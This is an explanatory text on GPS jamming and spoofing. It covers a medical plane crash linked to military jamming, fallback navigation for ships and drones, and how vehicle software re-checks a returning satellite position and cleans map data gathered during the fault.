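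Funk (2026), in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*, reports that the authorities had warned pilots about the jamming. AOPA says it is unclear whether the medical plane's crew knew. The notice in their briefing gave the affected area as coded coordinates, and they had less than an hour to prepare.

After the crash, the U.S. Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) advised pilots to check their position by other means, tell controllers immediately and know the minimum safe altitudes. A minimum safe altitude works much like the margin in a safety filter. It is higher than all the terrain in an area, so a pilot who stays above it stays clear of the ground without knowing exactly where in that area the aircraft is.

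### Ships and drones

A ship usually has more time to respond than an aircraft because it can slow down, and it can use radar to see the coast and other vessels. Traficom calls radar the most important alternative to satellite navigation, but warns that some radar displays take their heading from a satellite compass. During interference, the picture on these displays may start to rotate.

The U.S. Department of the Interior warns that GPS interference can disable a drone's geofencing, obstacle avoidance and return-to-home function. Drones commonly fly home when they lose their radio link, but a drone that has lost its position can't rely on this. Hovering also requires a position reference, because wind would otherwise carry the drone away. Landing on the spot requires the least information, though it can endanger people below.

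### Trusting a sensor again

When satellite positioning returns at a tunnel exit, Saad Saoud and colleagues' software compares the new position with the tunnel estimate using a chi-squared test. It also checks that the position fits the map, the car's motion and the clock. The position enters the filter only after several measurements in a row have passed, and its weight then increases gradually.

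As in the Kalman example, the gate is widest after a long outage. Suppose that when a car leaves the tunnel, its estimated position along the road has a standard deviation of 3 metres and the satellite position has a standard deviation of 1 metre. A three-standard-deviation gate then accepts differences of up to 9.5 metres. A reflected signal that puts the car 8 metres too far forward would pass and, if given full weight, would move the estimate by 7.2 metres.

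Requiring the position to pass the check several times in a row removes erratic positions, but a steady offset of 8 metres passes every time. Waiting helps if the car drives away from the building that caused the reflection, although the dead-reckoning error grows in the meantime. The map check would catch a sideways offset of that size, but probably not one along a straight road.

If the satellite position keeps failing the test, Saad Saoud and colleagues would trust it less or switch to a fallback, rather than let the estimate jump to an unverified position. The dead-reckoned estimate may be the wrong one, and another absolute reference, such as a sign with known coordinates, could show which is wrong.

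A vehicle that searches its map from scratch can mistake a similar-looking place for its true location. Two matches at different places are better evidence than one if the distance between them on the map agrees with odometry, except in long identical corridors. ISD-SLAM avoids the search, but any error from the gap in sensing remains.

Even an accurate correction can be dangerous if it reaches the controller all at once. If a car's position estimate suddenly moves half a metre sideways, the controller may steer sharply to remove the apparent offset. Robot software therefore often keeps two estimates. The controller steers by one that only adds up measured motion and never jumps, while the route planner uses another that includes the corrections. The planner can then shift the path gradually, for example by half a metre over five seconds. The car is off its intended path until the shift is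 complete, so the safety margin has to include the remaining distance.

The system should also correct or discard any map data gathered during the fault. If the GNSS positions were false but the lidar worked, the scans are correct but in the wrong place. Removing the satellite factors and solving the graph again may be enough to fix this. If someone deceived the lidar, the scans can contain walls that don't exist, and the system should discard them. In either case, the suspect period starts at the last independently confirmed position, not at the alarm. If a vehicle is driving at 10 metres per second and the alarm comes 85 seconds late, at least 850 metres of the map are suspect.
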